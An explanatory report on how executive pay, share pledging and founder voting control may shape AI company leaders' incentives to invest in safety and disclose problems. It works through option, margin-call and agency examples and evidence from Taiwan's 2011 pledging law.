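# How executive pay, share pledging and founder control affect AI company leaders' incentives on safety

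## How AI company leaders are paid, and what a share pledge is

Executive pay is the mix of cash, shares and rights to shares that a company gives to the people who run it. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly to learn whether it makes managers serve shareholders, take more or less risk, and report results honestly. Those questions also matter at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), whose leaders decide how much to spend on preventing harm from AI systems and what to tell the public about the systems' abilities. Many of these leaders have most of their wealth in one company's stock, and a few control far more votes than their shares alone would give them. Almost none of the research covers AI companies, so most of what follows comes from listed firms in other industries.

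### Shares, options and restricted stock

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, normally with one vote. A founder with 10 million shares at $100 each has a stake worth $1 billion, which loses $10 million in value for every dollar the price falls. Founders mostly hold stock they have had since the company began, while hired executives get theirs as pay. *Executive Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, 2017) describes a typical US pay package as a combination of salary, an annual bonus, payouts from multi-year bonus plans, stock options and restricted stock.

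A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, according to the notes to the Associated Press's yearly pay survey. The holder of an option to buy at $100 gains $50 by using it when the share trades at $150. Whether the share trades at $60 or $10, the holder lets the option lapse and gains nothing.

Restricted stock is shares, or units that become shares, that the holder fully owns only after meeting conditions, such as working at the company for a set time or reaching a performance target. The shares vest when the holder meets those conditions. An executive with 4,000 restricted shares that vest evenly over four years gets 1,000 of them each year. If the price falls from $100 to $60, each share is still worth $60.

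Edmans and colleagues found that options fell from 49% of the pay of chief executives (CEOs) in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 2000 to 16% in 2014, while restricted stock rose from 7% to 44%. The pay consultants Hylas and Sine (2025), in *Pulse on Pay*, describe the same move away from options. In 2025 the median S&P 500 chief executive received $17.7 million, and the median stock award was $10.9 million, according to Batish (2026), in *2026 Equilar*, a survey of company filings. Much of the classic research on options therefore describes pay packages that large companies have since moved away from, so applying it to leaders today calls for some care.

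### Delta, vega and votes

A leader's incentives usually come more from existing holdings than from a year's pay. Edmans and colleagues report that, for the typical US executive, share price movements change the value of existing holdings by several times as much as they change annual pay. Researchers therefore look at everything the leader already owns.

Delta is the change in a leader's wealth when the share price moves by 1%. The founder with $1 billion of stock has a delta of $10 million. The median S&P 500 chief executive in 2014 had the equivalent of $67 million in stock, and so a delta of about $670,000. (Edmans and colleagues advise against this use of the word, because an option's delta properly means its change in value per dollar of share price. Savaşer and Şişli‐Ciamarra are among the researchers who use the 1% version, which suits comparisons between leaders.)

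The same median chief executive owned 0.34% of the company, including options. If the company spends $10 million on a safety team with no return to shareholders, the chief executive loses about $34,000. If delaying a product lowers the share price by 5%, the chief executive loses more than $3 million. Leaders with small percentage stakes worth large sums may therefore have little financial reason to resist spending on safety, but considerable reason to resist delaying a product for safety.

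Vega is the change in a leader's wealth when the volatility of the share price, a measure of how widely it swings over a year, rises by one percentage point. Suppose a $100 share will end the year at either $90 or $110, with equal odds. An option to buy at $100 then pays $5 on average. If the two outcomes are $50 and $150 instead, the average share price is unchanged but the option pays $25 on average. Plain shares therefore have a vega of roughly zero, while options have a positive one. A million five-year options to buy a $100 share at $100 are worth about $34.5 million at 40% volatility and $35.3 million at 41%, a vega of $0.8 million, using the standard Black–Scholes pricing formula with interest rates set to zero. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, point out that options could also lead a cautious manager to take less risk, because they tie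 more of the manager's wealth to the company's fortunes.

Neither number measures control, because in a company with dual-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one. The founder holds 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, and so can outvote all the other shareholders combined while bearing a tenth of any loss.

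AI company leaders vary widely in how much of their companies they own and control. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, holds no direct equity in the company and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment, as Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. Elon Musk was to control more than 82% of the votes at SpaceX, a rocket and AI company, when it listed in June 2026, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Hired chief executives of large listed companies fall between the two, since they have sizeable stock awards but few votes. Findings about leaders in one of these positions may not apply to those in the others.

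### A share pledge from start to finish

In a share pledge, an owner puts up shares as collateral for a loan and keeps the voting rights. Pledging is popular with founders and other large shareholders who need cash, as Bloomberg's *Why China Is Worried About Forced Selling of Company Shares* explains. Newspapers also write that a founder has "pledged" shares when the founder has announced a plan to donate them, which doesn't involve a loan.

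A founder who pledges $100 million of stock and borrows $40 million starts with a loan-to-value ratio, the loan divided by the market value of the collateral, of 40%. The contract sets a ceiling on this ratio, say 60%. While the price holds up, the founder only pays interest. The loan reaches the ceiling if the price falls by one third, which leaves the stock worth about $67 million ($40 million ÷ 0.60).

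If the share price then falls by 40%, the collateral is worth $60 million, the ratio rises to 67%, and the lender makes a margin call, which is a demand for cash or more collateral. According to the legal commentator Cydney Posner, the borrower can add company stock, substitute other assets or pay down the loan. Here, adding $6.7 million of stock or repaying $4 million would be enough. If the founder can do neither, the lender sells pledged shares. Each sale shrinks the collateral as well as the loan, so the lender has to sell $10 million of stock, a sixth of what the founder pledged, to get back to 60% ($30 million owed against $50 million of stock). If those sales push the price down another 5%, the ratio rises to 63% and the lender must sell nearly $4 million more.

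Dou, Masulis and Zein (2019), in *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock*, describe how such a spiral can spread, since the falling price may trigger margin calls on other insiders' loans. In 2018, margin calls hit pledged stock equal to 17.8% of the shares of Boomsense, a Chinese telecommunications company, according to Caixin Global's *Margin Calls Loom as Prices of Pledged Shares Plunge* (2018). A forced sale can also end a founder's control of a company. Fortune (2024) reported that lenders to Charif Souki, chairman of the gas company Tellurian, sold most of his stock, leaving him a stake of under 1%.

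Actual terms vary. US brokers must require the borrower's own equity to stay at 25% or more of the value of the securities, and many require 30% to 40%. A 40% equity requirement is equivalent to a 60% loan-to-value ceiling. The *Investor Bulletin*, written by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission for ordinary investors, warns that a broker can raise its requirement without notice and may be able to sell without making a margin call. A founder with a very large stake can presumably negotiate easier terms. In Taiwan, Dou and colleagues report, insiders can borrow up to 60% of the shares' value on the first day and must usually keep collateral worth 120% of the loan. Someone who borrows the maximum there faces a margin call if the shares fall by about 28% (1 − 0.60 × 1.2).

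A founder's incentives also depend heavily on whether the lender can claim assets beyond the pledged shares. If the collateral drops to $30 million against a $40 million debt, a lender with a recourse loan can pursue the founder's house and savings for the missing $10 million. Under a non-recourse loan, the founder can hand over the shares and keep the borrowed cash. Dou and colleagues note that a non-recourse pledge therefore resembles an option and may encourage risk, whereas a recourse loan gives the borrower reason to keep the company out of trouble.

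### Why founders borrow instead of selling

Selling shares would raise the same cash without this danger, but the founder would give up votes and owe tax on the gain. At an illustrative rate of 20%, a founder whose shares cost almost nothing must sell $50 million of stock to have $40 million to spend. A loan defers that tax for as long as it lasts. Investors may also read a large sale as a sign that the founder expects bad news.

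A pledge is much less visible than a sale. US insiders must report open-market sales within two business days, but a pledge appears only in the proxy statement, the document a company sends before its annual shareholder meeting. Fabisik (2019), in *Why do U.S. CEOs pledge their own company's stock?*, writes that a chief executive who repays the loan shortly before the statement's cut-off date might avoid disclosing the pledge.

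Fabisik examined the proxy statements of US listed companies from 2007 to 2016 and found that 7.6% of the companies had a chief executive who had pledged shares. These executives had pledged 38% of their shares on average. The mean loan was $65 million and the median $4.9 million, so a small number of very large loans pull up the average. About a third of the borrowers were founders, compared with 11% of other chief executives. In 90.5% of cases, the executives seem to have borrowed to get cash while keeping their stock. The rest borrowed to buy more shares or as part of a hedge against a price fall. Fabisik inferred these purposes from trading records, but cash remained the motive in more than two thirds of cases under every alternative rule tried.

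### Why so much of the evidence comes from Taiwan, China and US listed companies

Researchers study share pledging in Taiwan because companies there must announce any change in an insider's pledge within five business days, and they publish every insider's pledged holdings monthly. Pledging is also common enough there to study. Insiders had pledged shares in about half of the 8,003 company-years that Dou and colleagues examined, which covered 840 firms from 2003 to 2013. In 2011 Taiwan's legislature somewhat unexpectedly passed a law that removed the voting rights from shares an insider pledged beyond half of their holding. The law gave researchers a natural experiment, meaning a rule change or accident that alters incentives at some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to the firms' plans.

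China provides evidence of pledging on a large scale. Dou and colleagues report that during a market slide in 2018, brokers there sold off insiders' pledged stock at 36 or more listed companies. The United States has long, detailed records of executive pay, and companies there have disclosed pledges since August 2006, but only once a year. Unlisted companies, including OpenAI, publish far less and have no daily share price from which to calculate a delta or trigger a margin call.

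Researchers disagree about how well the Asian results apply to other markets. Dou and colleagues argue that the margin-call terms behind the price spirals are virtually identical across markets. Fabisik doubts that the results extend to the United States, which has higher governance standards. Both points seem fair. Forced sales probably work in much the same way elsewhere, but a leader's response to the threat of one may depend more on the board, the courts and the type of loan. Taiwan does resemble the founder-led AI companies in one respect, since about two thirds of the company-years in the sample had a controlling shareholder.

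### Safety investment and candour

This report considers AI companies' decisions about safety investment and candour. Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a company devotes to preventing harm from its AI systems, and the delay it accepts to do so. Candour means disclosing bad news, risks and the limits of a product promptly and accurately. It includes the accuracy of capability claims, which are public statements about what an AI system can do now or will soon do.

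Pay may well affect safety investment and disclosure differently. Safety investment uses up resources now, and much of its benefit goes later to people who own no shares. Disclosing a problem uses almost no resources, but the leader can lose money when the market reacts. If the pledged stock behind the founder's $40 million loan in the earlier example has already slipped to $70 million, another 5% fall brings a margin call. The founder then has a reason to avoid reckless projects, and an equally good reason to withhold an embarrassing test result until the price recovers.

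Researchers disagree about whether pledging leads insiders to take more or less risk. In *Share Pledging of Insiders and Corporate Debt Contracting*, Shen and Zhang expect it to encourage riskier investment, while Dou and colleagues expect less risk-taking. Shen and Zhang also expect insiders who fear margin calls to delay bad news. Ordinary stock and options can create conflicting incentives too. In *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) argue that a high delta, meaning that a manager's wealth is sensitive to the share price, rewards the manager for inflating results but also exposes a cautious manager to the added risk of doing so. They argue that a high vega, meaning that the manager's wealth is sensitive to the share price's volatility, only encourages misreporting.

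These studies also measure financial risk rather than safety risk, using things like swings in the share price, borrowing, and spending on research and development. Dou and colleagues count a cut in research spending as a sign of caution. At an AI company, some of that spending is safety research, so a leader could become more cautious in the financial sense by cutting it.

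## What economic theory predicts about risk and honesty

Suppose an AI company has a new product ready, and its leader can launch it now or test it first. If the leader launches it untested, there is a 90% chance that it works and the company is worth $120 billion, and a 10% chance that it fails seriously and the company is worth $20 billion. The company's expected value is therefore $110 billion. Testing would catch any fault, but the cost and delay would leave the company worth $112 billion for certain.

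Shareholders should want the test, because launching with it is worth $2 billion more on average than launching without it. A leader who owns ordinary shares should want it too, especially if most of the leader's wealth is in the company and a failure would wipe out much of it. Restricted stock that vests with time creates the same incentive. The usual argument for paying executives in stock is that it aligns their interests with shareholders' in this way. But that alignment doesn't guarantee safety. If testing cost another $3 billion, an untested launch would be worth more on average, and many shareholders would prefer it.

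### How options, targets and pledges change the choice

Options with an exercise price of $110 billion reverse the leader's preference. (Real options cover single shares, but pricing the whole company simplifies the arithmetic.) After an untested launch, the options pay $10 billion with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, or $9 billion on average. After testing, they pay $2 billion. A leader with options on 1% of the company therefore expects $90 million from launching untested and $20 million from testing. This leader loses very little if the launch fails, because the options can't be worth less than zero.

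The leader's choice depends on the exercise price. If it is $20 billion, the options are worth $90 billion after an untested launch and $92 billion after testing, so the leader prefers testing, as the shareholders do. At $40 billion, the options are worth $72 billion either way, and above that the leader prefers the untested launch. Options that a leader received years ago, when the company was much smaller, may therefore create much the same incentives as shares.

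Restricted stock with a performance target can resemble a new option. If the stock vests only when the company reaches $115 billion, the leader has a 90% chance of getting it if the company launches without testing and no chance if it tests first.

Suppose a founder owns 10% of the company and has pledged the whole stake, with the same 60% ceiling on the loan-to-value ratio as in the earlier example. The company trades at $118 billion because investors don't yet know that the product needs testing. If the founder has borrowed $3.6 billion, the margin call comes when the company's value falls to $60 billion. Testing eliminates the 10% risk of that happening after an untested launch, so the founder has one more reason to test.

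If the founder has borrowed $6.9 billion instead, the lender makes a margin call when the company's value falls to $115 billion. In that case testing makes a call certain, because the company will be worth $112 billion, while launching carries only a 10% chance of one. The founder's stake is still worth $200 million more on average with testing, but launching makes a call 90 percentage points less likely. The founder therefore gains from launching if the tax, lost votes and shares sold at a bad price in a call would cost more than about $220 million ($200 million ÷ 0.9), which is only 2% of the stake.

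A margin threshold can therefore encourage a founder to be cautious when the safe choice keeps the company above the threshold, and to gamble when only the risky choice can. In *Insider Share Pledging, Managerial Risk-Taking, and Corporate Policies*, Wei (2019) emphasises caution, and expects executives who fear a margin call to pass up risky but profitable projects. Wei also notes that a pledge lets executives spread their wealth beyond the company, which could make them less cautious. Outsiders often won't be able to tell which effect is stronger, because the number of pledged shares in a proxy statement doesn't show where the threshold is.

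### Why a borrower may keep quiet

Suppose the company's value has fallen to $65 billion, and the founder who borrowed $3.6 billion faces a margin call at $60 billion. An internal test turns up a flaw that would take $10 billion off the company's value if investors knew about it. Disclosing the flaw would lower the value to $55 billion and lead the lender to make the margin call, while saying nothing would keep the value at $65 billion and avoid the call.

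A shareholder with no loan who plans to hold for ten years has much less reason to hide the flaw, since the shares will lose the $10 billion sooner or later. The founder with the loan can gain from delay alone, because better news may lift the price before the flaw comes out, or the founder may find the cash to repay part of the loan.

Silence is also a gamble, because the flaw may come out before the founder is safe. Suppose the chance of that is 30%, and the concealment would then bring lawsuits and lost trust on top of the margin call. The founder still gains on average from silence unless those added penalties cost more than 2.3 times as much as the call. The motive to conceal largely disappears if the company trades at $90 billion, because its value would stay well above the threshold after disclosure.

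The same founder may also put off repairing the flaw if the repair means withdrawing the product, since that would alert investors to a problem. So a pledge that discouraged launching an untested product when the share price was high could discourage both disclosure and repair once the price is low. Wei similarly predicts that executives with pledged shares will prop up reported earnings when a margin call threatens.

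### Agency and borrowed money

Much of this reasoning goes back to Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which describes an agency relationship as one in which a principal, such as a company's shareholders, hires an agent, such as its chief executive, and hands over some decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent won't always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the loss from decisions that still go against the principal's interests.

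Jensen and Meckling also explain how debt can make owners reckless. They point out that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to try long shots, keeping most of the gains while the lenders bore most of the losses. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own losses are capped at a small amount.

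The launch example works the same way if the company owes $60 billion. After an untested launch, the shareholders keep $60 billion with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, or $54 billion on average. After testing, they keep $52 billion. The lenders expect $56 billion from an untested launch and $60 billion from testing. Skipping the test therefore costs the lenders $4 billion on average; $2 billion of that goes to the shareholders and the rest is lost. Ordinary shares in a heavily indebted company can therefore give a leader the same incentive as options. In this example, shareholders do better on average from an untested launch once the debt exceeds $40 billion.

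Lenders who expect this will lend less for the same promised repayment. Ignoring interest, they would lend $56 billion for a promise of $60 billion, so the owners bear the $2 billion loss themselves. This gives owners a reason to accept monitoring and contractual limits in exchange for better terms. But Jensen and Meckling doubt that any contract could cover every risky decision unless the lenders more or less ran the company.

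A founder's non-recourse loan has the same option-like effect. If the founder with a 10% stake borrows more than $4 billion this way, the untested launch becomes the better bet for them, even if the loan has no margin call provision.

Voting control creates a separate agency problem, because a founder who controls the votes but owns a tenth of the shares bears only a tenth of the cost of pursuing a personal aim with company money. That aim might be a rushed launch or a safety programme that other shareholders consider excessive. Theory alone can't predict how the founder will use the extra freedom that voting control gives.

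### Why options may not make a leader bolder

Economists call an option's payoff convex because the option gains from a wider spread of outcomes, as the earlier vega example showed. Smith and Stulz (1985), in *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies*, argued that managers' pay partly explains why some companies protect themselves against risks that others accept. Managers with most of their wealth in one company tend to avoid risks that shareholders with many investments would take. Options can offset that caution, as Wei summarises the argument. Boards may therefore want options to encourage risk, up to a point.

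The comparison of $9 billion with $2 billion assumes that the leader cares only about averages. Suppose the exercise price is $50 billion and the leader holds options on 1% of the company. An untested launch is then worth $630 million on average to the leader, with a 10% chance of nothing, while testing gives a certain $620 million. A leader who cared only about averages would launch without testing, but most people without another fortune would surely take the certain $620 million.

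*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter 2000) models a cautious manager who is paid with an option on assets the manager controls. The manager adjusts the riskiness of the assets as their value changes. Under the manager's best strategy, the assets end up worth either far more or far less than the option's exercise price. As their value approaches zero, the manager takes more and more risk, since the option will be worthless without a large recovery. In some cases, though, the manager takes less risk than when investing personal money. Giving the manager more options also reduces risk-taking. An earlier paper on fund managers, *The Optimal Dynamic Investment Policy for A Fund Manager* (Carpenter 1997), also found that managers moderate their risks as the assets grow large.

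In 2004 the economist Stephen Ross described three ways an option can affect a leader's willingness to take risks. Its convexity encourages risk-taking, while tying more of the leader's wealth to the share price encourages caution. The option also makes the leader richer, which can change how much risk the leader is willing to accept. Together, these effects can make the leader more or less willing to take risks.

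Vega, the sensitivity of an option's value to share-price volatility, is a flawed measure of incentives because the Black–Scholes formula prices an option for an investor who can hedge it, and executives often can't. A high vega doesn't establish that a leader wants more risk unless one also knows the options' exercise prices and the leader's other wealth. The prediction that options make leaders bolder seems most reliable when the share price has fallen far below the exercise price and the leader has little else to lose.

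### Pressure from today's share price

Leaders sometimes care about the share price on a particular day, because they are about to sell or because the company needs to issue stock. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this can lead to harmful cuts in investment even when investors are fully rational. In Stein's model, investors use current earnings to forecast future ones. Managers can raise current earnings by skipping investments that investors can't see, at a cost to next year's earnings. Each manager then rejects any hidden investment whose return is below a hurdle rate *h*, given by

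1 + *h* = (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *π*) × (1 + *πa* ÷ *r*)

Here *r* is the return that shareholders require, *π* is the fraction of shares the manager is about to sell, and *a* is the weight that investors put on current earnings in their forecasts. If *r* is 10%, a manager who isn't selling any shares accepts every investment that returns at least 10%, as shareholders would wish. If the manager is about to sell a tenth of the shares and *a* is 0.5, the manager accepts only investments that return at least 83%. These values for *π* and *a* are only illustrative, but they suggest that even a small planned sale can change which investments a manager accepts.

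Investors expect managers to do this and discount reported earnings accordingly, so they aren't fooled. But if a manager stopped, the company would look worse than it really was, so no manager has a reason to stop. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each person gains by defecting.

The theory applies to spending that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary costs. Investors can see a new factory but probably can't see whether a safety team had an extra month to examine a model. Safety work that a company publishes in a form outsiders can check should be less vulnerable to cuts. Stein points out that the theory is hard to test because the investments that show up clearly in the accounts are the ones managers are least likely to cut.

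The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers who care about the share price have no reason to be short-sighted, because the market rewards good long-term investments. His evidence included start-ups with high share prices and no profits. Stein replied that a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so its managers gain little by inflating them. If *a* is 0.05 in the calculation above, the hurdle rate falls from 83% to 28%.

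Young AI companies can face similar pressure, though their investors usually watch a different measure. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, modelled a manager who divides effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins. Investors learn most about the manager's ability from the task the manager works on hardest, so they give that measure more weight. This gives the manager a reason to keep improving it. In the model, a company that investors value for its growth will therefore pursue growth for too long and then switch to margins too abruptly. Their example is Amazon, whose analysts looked almost entirely at growth until about the end of 1999 and then turned to costs and profits.

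If investors judge an AI company by its user numbers or its scores on capability tests, then by the same logic its leader will probably neglect work that affects neither. This extends the model, which covers only growth and margins. A longer vesting period should help, since it reduces the number of shares the leader can sell soon. Aghion and Stein suggest that boards still let managers sell early because managers sometimes need cash.

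### When the share price is too high

Jensen (2004), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, later identified a case in which stock-based pay does make matters worse. Jensen defines equity as overvalued when the company can't, except by luck, produce the results that would justify its share price. The AI company in the example was overvalued at $118 billion. Its leader could explain the need for testing and let the value fall to $112 billion, or launch the product and hope for $120 billion.

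Jensen argues that when a company's shares are overpriced, its leaders tend to defend the price. They use the shares to buy other companies, spend heavily on risky projects that investors like, and may eventually turn to fraud. Leaders with a lot of stock and options have the most to lose from a correction, so Jensen compares paying them in equity to throwing gasoline on a fire. Takeovers can't solve the problem, because it is hard to profit from buying an overpriced company. A chief executive who tried to talk the price down might lose their job.

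Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, is Jensen's main example. At its peak the market valued Enron at $70 billion, and Jensen guesses that it was worth about $30 billion. In trying to protect the other $40 billion, its managers destroyed the sound business as well. Toby Lenk, who ran the online toy shop eToys, saw the danger when the company's first day of trading in 1999 raised the value of Lenk's shares to $850 million. "This is bad," Lenk told the finance chief. "We're going to live to regret this." The company nonetheless built capacity for $500 million of sales, sold $200 million at its peak, and filed for bankruptcy 21 months after its listing.

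The theory implies that if a company's share price depends on what investors think its AI systems will soon do, a leader who knows that they expect too much has a strong reason not to correct them. But Jensen offers limited evidence for the theory. Most of the cases are companies that had already collapsed or lost most of their value, and the $30 billion figure is a guess. Outsiders also can't easily check whether managers privately believe that they can meet expectations. Jensen recommends that boards regularly talk to short sellers, the investors who bet that a share price will fall, because these investors have looked hard for reasons to think a company is overvalued.

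### Work that is hard to measure

A board could try to balance these pressures by paying the leader directly for safety, but a bonus has to be tied to something measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, some much harder to measure than others.

Suppose a leader finds an hour of product work and an hour of safety work equally tiring. The leader will choose to do both only if an extra hour of either earns the same. If nobody can measure safety work, an hour of it earns nothing, so any bonus for product work draws the leader's time away from safety. The best contract may then be a fixed wage, even when product work is easy to measure. This conclusion assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

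Noisy measures also make the worker's pay depend partly on luck. In the model, the worker accepts this risk only for extra pay equal to half the worker's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the pay. Doubling the bonus rate quadruples this extra pay. A board that ties a large bonus to an unreliable safety score would therefore pay a lot for a weak incentive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known example is the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers to a statewide test in order to get a better performance rating.

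One remedy is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI company could pay its product staff bonuses and its safety staff fixed salaries. That wouldn't solve the problem for the chief executive, who still decides how much computing power each group gets and when to launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one. For example, a company could bar anyone from launching a product before an independent team has tested it. Such a rule may work better than a safety bonus if the chief executive can't waive it.

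### Harm to people outside the company

The examples so far have counted only losses to the company, its investors and its leader. Suppose that if the untested product failed, it would also do $500 billion of harm to other people. With that harm included, an untested launch is worth $60 billion on average, against $112 billion for testing. If the victims can't sue, the harm doesn't affect the value of anyone's shares. If they can, they will collect at most the $20 billion the company has left, which lowers the shareholders' average return from launching by at most $2 billion, to $108 billion.

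If testing were more expensive and left the company worth $105 billion, it would still be better for society by $45 billion, but shareholders would do better on average by launching without the test, which would leave them with $108 billion. The shareholders' figures would be the same if the harm were $5 trillion. A larger shareholding doesn't remove this incentive either. A leader with 10% of the company would gain $300 million on average by skipping the test, and a leader with all of it would gain $3 billion.

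*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which the people who might cause harm have too few assets to pay for it. They take too little care because they will never have to pay for all the harm. The problem arises for large companies as well as poor individuals, since a large company can cause an accident whose harm exceeds its assets.

The size of the problem depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that these rules create different incentives when the company can't pay in full. A negligence rule clearly benefits a careful company, which can keep its remaining assets after an accident. It also matters whether care takes money or only effort. If an accident bankrupts a company, its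 shareholders would have lost the cash it spent on safety anyway, so that spending costs them somewhat less than it appears to.

Governments can require companies to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) found that such requirements can improve decisions about whether to do something dangerous and how carefully to do it, but may also keep out companies that ought to be allowed in but have few assets. Insurance tends to encourage care when the insurer can observe it. An insurer that could inspect an AI company's tests could charge more for an untested launch. If the insurer couldn't inspect them, the premium would be the same either way, and the company might have even less reason to test than it would without insurance.

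Shares reward a leader for protecting outsiders only to the extent that harming them would reduce the company's value. A leader may also care about outsiders for moral reasons, or fear regulation and a ruined reputation, and those motives could easily outweigh the financial ones in a particular case.

### Predictions for each type of holding

The table compares each type of holding with a fixed salary. "No sign" means theory doesn't predict a direction without more information. The last column covers safety work that costs the company money and brings it no benefit. Later sections test several of these predictions against data.

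| Holding | Safety work that raises the company's value | Candour | Safety work that benefits only outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held for the long term | More | Little effect, since bad news costs the holder sooner or later | Less |
| Shares the leader will soon sell | Less, if investors can't see the work | Less | Less |
| New options, with an exercise price near today's share price | No sign: convexity discourages it, but concentrated wealth may encourage it | Less, if the leader can soon use the options and sell | Less |
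| Old options, with a very low exercise price | More | Much like shares | Less |
| Restricted stock that vests with time | More | Little effect at first, less as a planned sale approaches | Less |
| Restricted stock with a price target that only a gamble can reach | Less | Less | Less |
| Pledge with a distant margin threshold | More | Little effect | Less |
| Pledge with a nearby margin threshold | No sign: more if the safe choice avoids a call, less if only a gamble can | Less | Less |
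| Large non-recourse loan against shares | Less | No sign | Less |
| Voting control with a small ownership stake | No sign: depends on the founder's aims | No sign | No sign |

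## Natural experiments and market data on share pledging

In theory, a share pledge can make a leader more cautious or more reckless, depending on how near a margin call is. It is hard to tell from ordinary company data which happens more often, because companies whose insiders pledge shares differ from other companies in many ways. Dou and colleagues found that such companies in Taiwan are larger, older and more indebted, and any of those differences might explain a low share price or cautious spending. Studies of Taiwan's 2011 voting law largely avoid this problem, because the law pushed some insiders to cut their pledges regardless of how their companies were doing.

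### Taiwan's 2011 voting rule

The law is Article 197-1 of Taiwan's Company Act, which the Ministry of Economic Affairs publishes in English, and it covers directors of companies that issue shares to the public. If a director pledges more than half of the shares they held when they joined the board, they can't vote the excess. For example, a director who joined with 10 million shares and has pledged 8 million can't vote 3 million of them but can still vote the other 7 million. The 3 million also don't count towards the votes present at a shareholder meeting.

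Legislators worried that heavy pledging could make price falls worse, that margin calls could leave large blocks of stock with lenders, and that insiders could use the borrowed money to manipulate share prices. But the ministry and the securities regulator opposed the proposal. Critics said that a pledge only gives the lender a claim on the shares and so shouldn't affect votes, and that nobody knew how companies would treat the excluded votes. According to press reports that Dou and colleagues cite, observers expected the proposal to fail at its first active discussion on 8 June 2011. Insiders therefore had little reason to cut their pledges before then. The proposal survived the discussion, and the legislature passed it on 25 October.

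The rule had a possible loophole. The law firm Lee and Li explains that, under a December 2011 ministry ruling, companies count the pledges on their shareholder register on the day before the register closes for a meeting. A director with enough cash could in principle repay a loan just before that day and borrow again afterwards.

The law mattered most to controlling shareholders with a strong rival. Suppose the director with 10 million shares has a rival with 4 million. Unless the director reduces the pledge, their votes fall from 10 million to 7 million, while the rival keeps 4 million. Dou and colleagues classed a controlling shareholder as threatened if the rival would then have more than half as many votes as they did, as in this example. They compared pledging in 2009–2010 with pledging in 2011–2012.

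| Main decision maker | Companies | Average part of stake pledged, 2009–2010 | Average part of stake pledged, 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling shareholder, over half pledged, control threatened | 22 | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Controlling shareholder, over half pledged (includes the 22 above) | 44 | 79.4% | 62.6% |
| Controlling shareholder, up to half pledged | 83 | 34.1% | 31.0% |
| Managers of a company with no controlling shareholder, over half pledged | 54 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

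The threatened shareholders cut their pledges by 24 percentage points, while managers with no control to protect cut theirs by only 5 points. The threatened shareholders still had more than half of their shares pledged on average. The experiment therefore compares very heavy pledging with heavy pledging, and provides no data on leaders who went from no pledge to a small one.

### The effect on shareholders' wealth

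Dou and colleagues matched the affected companies with similar ones in the same industry whose insiders had pledged no shares. When the law passed, the shares of companies with threatened controlling shareholders rose 2.5 percentage points more over three days than those of the matched companies, after adjusting for general market movements. The difference was 1.9 points for all companies whose controlling shareholder had pledged more than half of their shares. The first discussion of the proposal in June had no clear effect, perhaps because investors still expected it to fail.

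The longer comparison used Tobin's Q, which is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by its total assets. Taiwanese shares fell by more than 30% in those years, so Q fell too, but it fell by 0.06 less at the affected companies than at their matches. At companies with threatened shareholders, Q fell by about 0.29, compared with about 0.42 at their matches. That difference of 0.13 was 9.6% of the average Q of 1.37.

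Dou and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the comparison using companies whose insiders had pledged less than half of their shares, which suggests that the results don't just reflect companies with pledging insiders holding up better in bad markets. The results also seem unlikely to come from the law taking votes away from entrenched owners, which could have raised company values whether or not those owners repaid their loans. Owners who stayed above the limit lost the votes on only about a tenth of their shares, and the results were similar when the companies where pledging hadn't fallen were left out.

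The design is good, but the samples are small. The main comparison covers 82 companies, including the matched companies, and the comparison for threatened shareholders covers 49. The 0.06 gain for the wider group is only weakly significant. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its exact size.

Taiwanese companies must announce pledges promptly, so daily share prices offer a separate check. Across 3,352 announcements of new or larger pledges, the share price fell by an average of 0.5% over three days. It fell by 0.8% when a controlling shareholder made a larger-than-median pledge, and by 1.0% when a controlling shareholder seemed to be borrowing to buy more shares. Smaller pledges at companies with a controlling shareholder had no statistically clear effect.

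### Less risk-taking but deeper crashes

Dou and colleagues studied the crash of summer 2008, when Taiwanese shares fell by about 30% in three months. Insiders who had pledged more than three quarters of their shares reduced their holdings by about 6% more than other insiders did. At companies where a heavily pledged insider owned at least 5% of the stock and sold some of it during the crisis, the shares fell by a further 19 percentage points, or 22 points against matched companies. Where such insiders didn't sell, the shares did no worse than those of companies without pledges.

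Forced selling is a plausible explanation, but falling prices also cause margin calls, so the data can't show how much of the extra fall came from the sales. Dou and colleagues call this result a correlation.

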